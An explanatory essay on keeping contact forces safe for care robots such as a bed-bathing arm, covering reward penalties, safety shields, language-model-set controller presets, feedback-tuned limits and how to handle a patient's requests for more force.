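The robot picks the highest score in each row. With λ at 0.05, it washes fresh soap off gently, but once the soap dries, the extra cleaning adds enough points to outweigh the penalty for using 200 newtons. With λ at 2, it stops washing. Setting λ to 0.1 would select the gentle stroke in both cases, but the designer would have to know in advance about dried soap and every other situation where force earns more points.

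A large penalty for harm doesn't always help in training either. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) trained a simulated robot arm to reach targets near a person. Giving it a large negative reward for collisions did not improve its training.

Marta (2025), in *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback*, argues that a single reward value can't capture most human goals, and develops methods that keep several objectives separate, which makes the trade-offs easier to see and adjust. But if the robot can still trade one objective for another, enough cleaning can outweigh the harm from excessive force.

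### Comfort inside a fixed limit

A fixed limit of, say, 40 newtons rules out the hard scrub, however much soap it would remove. The robot chooses the most comfortable of the remaining strokes, and can go over dried soap several times or soak it first. If the comfort model is wrong, the robot may choose an unpleasant stroke, but the force will still be below 40 newtons.

A shield enforces such a limit by blocking or replacing any of a policy's actions that would break it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes shields that check the action a policy has chosen from shields that give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield can also adjust an action. The filter in *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions* (2024) changes a robot arm's command only as much as needed to keep the arm's kinetic energy below a maximum.

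### Keeping a stopping manoeuvre ready

Thumm and Althoff's shield guarantees, under certain assumptions, that a robot arm will have stopped before a person can touch it. The policy chooses a new intermediate goal every 200 milliseconds. The shield runs every 4 milliseconds and does the following:

1. It takes the next small step of the planned path towards the goal and adds a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to a full stop along the same path.
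2. It computes all the space the arm would sweep through before coming to rest.
3. It computes all the space the person could occupy in that time, assuming that no joint of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second.
4. If the two spaces don't overlap, the robot takes the step. If they do, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

If braking takes 0.2 seconds, for example, the person's wrist could be anywhere within 40 centimetres of where it is now, plus the measurement error. The robot starts at rest and takes a step only if it can brake safely afterwards, so it always has a verified way to stop. The policy can therefore output any action during training, including random movements, without the robot hitting the person.

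In simulations with random targets, the arm without a shield had a dangerous collision in about 20 per cent of episodes, while the shielded arm had none. Both reached the target about 65 per cent of the time. Most of the shielded arm's failures were timeouts, usually because the simulated person blocked the way. In about 10 per cent of episodes, the person walked into the stopped robot.

When Thumm and Althoff placed the target so that the shortest path ran through the person, only the shielded arm learned to go around. A collision ended the episode, so the unshielded arm got little practice at the rest of the route. Every episode used the same recording of a person walking to a table and using a wrench, shifted slightly in time and position, so it is unclear how well the arm would learn around people who move differently. The guarantee against collisions, however, doesn't depend on the recording.

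This shield would make a bed bath impossible, because the robot would stop before the sponge reached the skin. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer et al., 2024) presents a version called SARA shield that permits contact. It works out which part of the robot could touch which part of the body, and whether the robot could trap the person there. It then slows the robot until its kinetic energy is below a pain or injury threshold for that kind of contact. The kind of contact matters because, in one study the paper cites, impacts had to be 5 to 20 times faster to cause critical skin injuries when the body part could move away than when it was trapped. In the paper's experiments, the robot stayed below the thresholds and performed significantly better than with earlier methods.

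Kinetic energy is a good measure of an impact but not of the pressing that follows. A motionless arm has no kinetic energy, even if it is pressing on a patient with a force of 200 newtons. SARA shield leaves sustained forces to a separate controller, and a bathing robot would need a controller that limits the force on the sponge.

The stopping manoeuvre needs to change as well. During a stroke, the robot should usually release the contact, since freezing would keep up the pressure. But if the robot is also holding up the patient's arm, letting go would drop it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that nobody can compute a shield when no safe action exists, and that the practical solution is to lower the safety requirements if possible. For a patient, that could mean allowing the force that the limit was supposed to prevent. A separate support for the patient's arm would be better,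 so that the robot can always let go.

### Text2Interaction

*Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024) combines a safety controller of this kind with preferences that people state in words. A person might ask the robot to hand over a screwdriver with the handle towards them. A language model then writes a plan, settings for the safety controller, and short programs that score how well each movement fits the request. The controller can stop the robot before any contact, allow contact at low speed, or make the arm yield so that contact forces stay low.

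The planner multiplies the estimated probability that each step will succeed by the probability that the person will like it. This avoids one problem with weighted sums, which the researchers illustrate with three ways of handing over the screwdriver. The probabilities below are made up to show the effect:

| Plan | Success, pick up and hand over | Preference, pick up and hand over | Sum | Product |
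|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy grip, handle hard to reach | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Grip on the very tip | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.0, 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.09 |
| Grip on the rod, handle towards the person | 0.7, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.7 | 2.9 | 0.27 |

The sum is higher for the grip on the tip, whose perfect preference score offsets its low chance of success, while the product is higher for the grip on the rod. Multiplying rules out any plan with a zero score, but the planner still trades success against preference when both are above zero. The safety controller therefore still has to enforce a separate force limit.

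In the user study, 18 people, 16 of them with robotics experience, took a screwdriver from a real robot arm. All but one preferred Text2Interaction to a planner that considered only success, and they reported being significantly more comfortable with it. All participants seem to have tried the success-only planner first, so some of the added comfort may come from getting used to the robot.

In a separate test on 15 simulated tasks, multiplying succeeded about as often as adding, or more often, and got significantly better preference scores, which came from handwritten formulas rather than people. Neither experiment compared the robot with and without its safety controller.

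Before the handovers, participants tried three controller presets and chose one. Among other differences, the presets limited the speed at which any point on the robot could touch someone to 0.05, 0.15 or 0.2 metres per second. Nobody chose the slowest preset, and half chose the fastest. In the earlier example of a hand trapped against a table by a 4-kilogram robot, those speeds would produce peak forces of about 27, 82 and 110 newtons, all below the 140-newton limit for slow contact. But for a similar arm that might hit someone's face, Zanella and colleagues calculated a maximum of 0.15 metres per second. Letting people choose a preset is reasonable if somebody has first checked that the fastest one is safe for the task.

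The same applies when a language model chooses the settings. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), reports that current models combining vision, language and action help choose a sensible plan, but keeping contact within physical limits still depends on a lower layer, such as a compliant controller or a shield. A language model could interpret "wash gently around the elbow" correctly and still make the robot press too hard.

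### A limit that people's feedback sets

In *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marta, Pek and colleagues (2022) use people's feedback to set how cautious the shield is. They aim for behaviour that people perceive as safe, arguing that formal methods usually restrict a robot too much by assuming worst-case behaviour from its surroundings.

The method has two loops. In the inner loop, the robot learns by trial and error while a shield blocks actions that break a limit θ. For a mobile robot moving among people, θ is the minimum distance it must keep from them. In the outer loop, people watch examples of what the robot has learned and give feedback, which changes θ. The robot then retrains with the new shield, and the process repeats until θ settles.

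In a lecture on the method, Pek (2022), in *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback*, explains how answers become a number. People choose from a scale that runs from "very unsafe" through "fine" to "very safe". "Fine" stands for the current estimate of what people want, and the other answers stand for values above or below it. For a minimum distance, "very unsafe" should mean a larger value. The program averages the answers and measures their spread, then draws $n$ samples from a bell curve with that average and spread. If the samples have mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the old estimate of θ has mean $\mu_\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\theta$, the new estimate is

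$$\hat{\sigma}_\theta^2 = \frac{1}{n/\sigma^2 + 1/\sigma_\theta^2}, \qquad \hat{\mu}_\theta = \hat{\sigma}_\theta^2\left(\frac{\mu_\theta}{\sigma_\theta^2} + \frac{n\bar{x}}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Suppose the old estimate is 1 metre with a standard deviation of 0.3, and four samples average 1.4 metres with a standard deviation of 0.4. The new estimate is 1.28 metres with a standard deviation of 0.17, so the robot stays 28 centimetres farther back and the estimate is more certain.

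$n$ is the number of samples drawn from the curve, not the number of people asked, so drawing 100 samples after asking four people would make θ look almost as certain as if 100 people had answered. Averaging can also hide disagreement, as pooled comparisons do. If half the group answers "very unsafe" and the other half "very safe", the robot doesn't change its distance, and the split shows only in the large spread of answers.

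Pek shows results for a simulated lunar lander, where using more than 85 per cent of the main engine's power counts as unsafe. Simulated people gave the feedback, and θ converged to the correct limit, though it took longer when half of the feedback was random.

Marta and colleagues then ran two user studies in which people judged a mobile robot navigating around humans. They report that the method settled on behaviour that people perceived as safe, coped with noisy feedback and could collect feedback on several policies at once. Unlike the lunar lander, the mobile robot had no known correct value for θ to converge to. The studies support the claim that feedback can tune a shield to how safe people feel, but they don't establish that the resulting distance prevents collisions.

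If the robot's sensors and controls work as expected, the shield keeps the robot outside distance θ. But the update can make θ too small for the robot to stop in time. People who get used to a robot, or who don't notice a near miss, will give answers that reduce θ. A stable θ means only that people's answers have become consistent.

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes two methods that learn limits from other evidence. One infers constraints from demonstrations, and the other, Safe RLHF, learns a reward and a constraint together from preferences. If a nurse's demonstrated washing strokes never exceeded 15 newtons, a robot might infer a limit there, but it couldn't tell whether she used no more force to avoid injury or because the soap came off easily.

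### A learned limit below a fixed one

A designer can use both kinds of limit for each body part $b$:

$$\text{force}_b \le \min(L_b,\ F_b)$$

The robot learns $L_b$ from the patient, while $F_b$ comes from evidence about pain and injury. If $F_b$ is 40 newtons and the patient finds anything above 12 unpleasant, the robot stays below 12. If she keeps asking for more force, $L_b$ can rise, but the robot still applies no more than 40. The thresholds that PrioriTouch learns from complaints could serve as $L_b$.

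A robot can also learn how to approach a limit without moving it. In *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026), the surroundings determine where the boundary is, and the system learns how early and how strongly to intervene for each operator. A simple version for the bathing arm would restrict how fast the force can rise:

$$\frac{d f}{d t} \le k\,(F - f)$$

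With $F$ at 20 newtons and $k$ at 2 per second, the force can rise by 20 newtons per second when it is at 10 newtons, but only by 4 newtons per second when it is at 18. A nervous patient could have a $k$ of 0.5, so the force can rise only a quarter as fast. Her feedback changes $k$ but not $F$.

### Firm massage

A fixed limit can forbid contact that someone wants. For example, a limit set at the onset of pain would rule out a firm massage, which may be meant to hurt a little. This is a good reason to set different limits for different tasks and parts of the body, but not to remove limits altogether.

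Zhang and colleagues describe limits on a force's strength, its rate of change and its cumulative total over time. These limits can differ between regions and phases of a task. In massage, their example of a task that depends on sustained contact, a robot could therefore be allowed to press hard on the large muscles of the back but hardly at all on the spine. A wide, soft tool would also help by keeping the pressure low.

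Deciding how far above the onset of pain the limit can go is harder, because there is little evidence about where injury begins. A healthy athlete and a patient whose skin tears easily should have different limits even if they ask for the same massage.

### When the model of the contact is wrong

Every guarantee here depends on assumptions. Thumm and Althoff assume that the robot follows its planned path exactly and that a tracking system locates the person's joints within a known error. A blanket over a patient could make the tracking error larger than assumed, and a spasm could exceed the assumed limit on how fast a person can move.

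The limit itself can also be wrong. The standard for industrial robots includes a mode that treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues object that heavy robots can exceed the force limits at that speed. In the trapped-hand example, a robot with an effective mass of 40 kilograms would produce about 433 newtons. They also cite tests in which the official limits were too high to prevent skin damage from sharp or edged objects, such as the edge of a sponge holder.

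Touch also makes the mathematics harder because, according to Zhang and colleagues, the equations change abruptly when a robot goes from moving freely to touching, sticking or sliding. A proof that holds for one of these often fails for the next. For example, a wet sponge that glides over soapy skin may suddenly stick where the skin is dry. They found no common benchmark that tests different safety methods on the same contact task, so it is hard to tell which would work best. Recordings of failures and near misses during contact are also scarce.

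Errors in the models are a reason to add protection rather than rely on ratings, which carry no guarantee. The designer can set the limit well below the estimated threshold, measure the force directly instead of predicting it, and use motors too weak to push much harder than the task requires. Weak motors limit the force even if the software has the wrong position for the patient's arm.

### When a patient asks for more force

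A patient who has lost some feeling in her forearm may ask the robot to scrub harder because she can barely feel the sponge. If the robot's force limit were purely learned, the robot would treat her request as evidence that more force is safe. If ten such requests each raised the limit by 3 newtons, it would go from 20 to 50 newtons. She would have no reason to stop asking, because the stronger strokes would still feel light.

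Refusing her outright also has a drawback, because it is her body and she may have a good reason for asking. The robot should find out what she wants, since "harder" might mean that her arm still feels soapy, which a second gentle stroke would fix. If she simply likes firm pressure, the robot can increase it up to the fixed limit and explain why it won't go further.

Requests for less contact are different because the robot can usually follow them immediately. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues) describes a robot that updates its safety controller when people tell it about areas to avoid, such as a coffee spill. A bathing robot could do the same when told "stay away from the bandage". If it misunderstood and avoided the whole arm, the arm would stay dirty, which is easier to fix than torn skin.

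Raising the fixed limit should require someone other than the patient to look at her skin. A nurse could examine the forearm, agree with her on a higher limit for a trial period and check for marks after each bath. The patient would still influence how firmly the robot washes her, but a high comfort rating could not raise the limit by itself.
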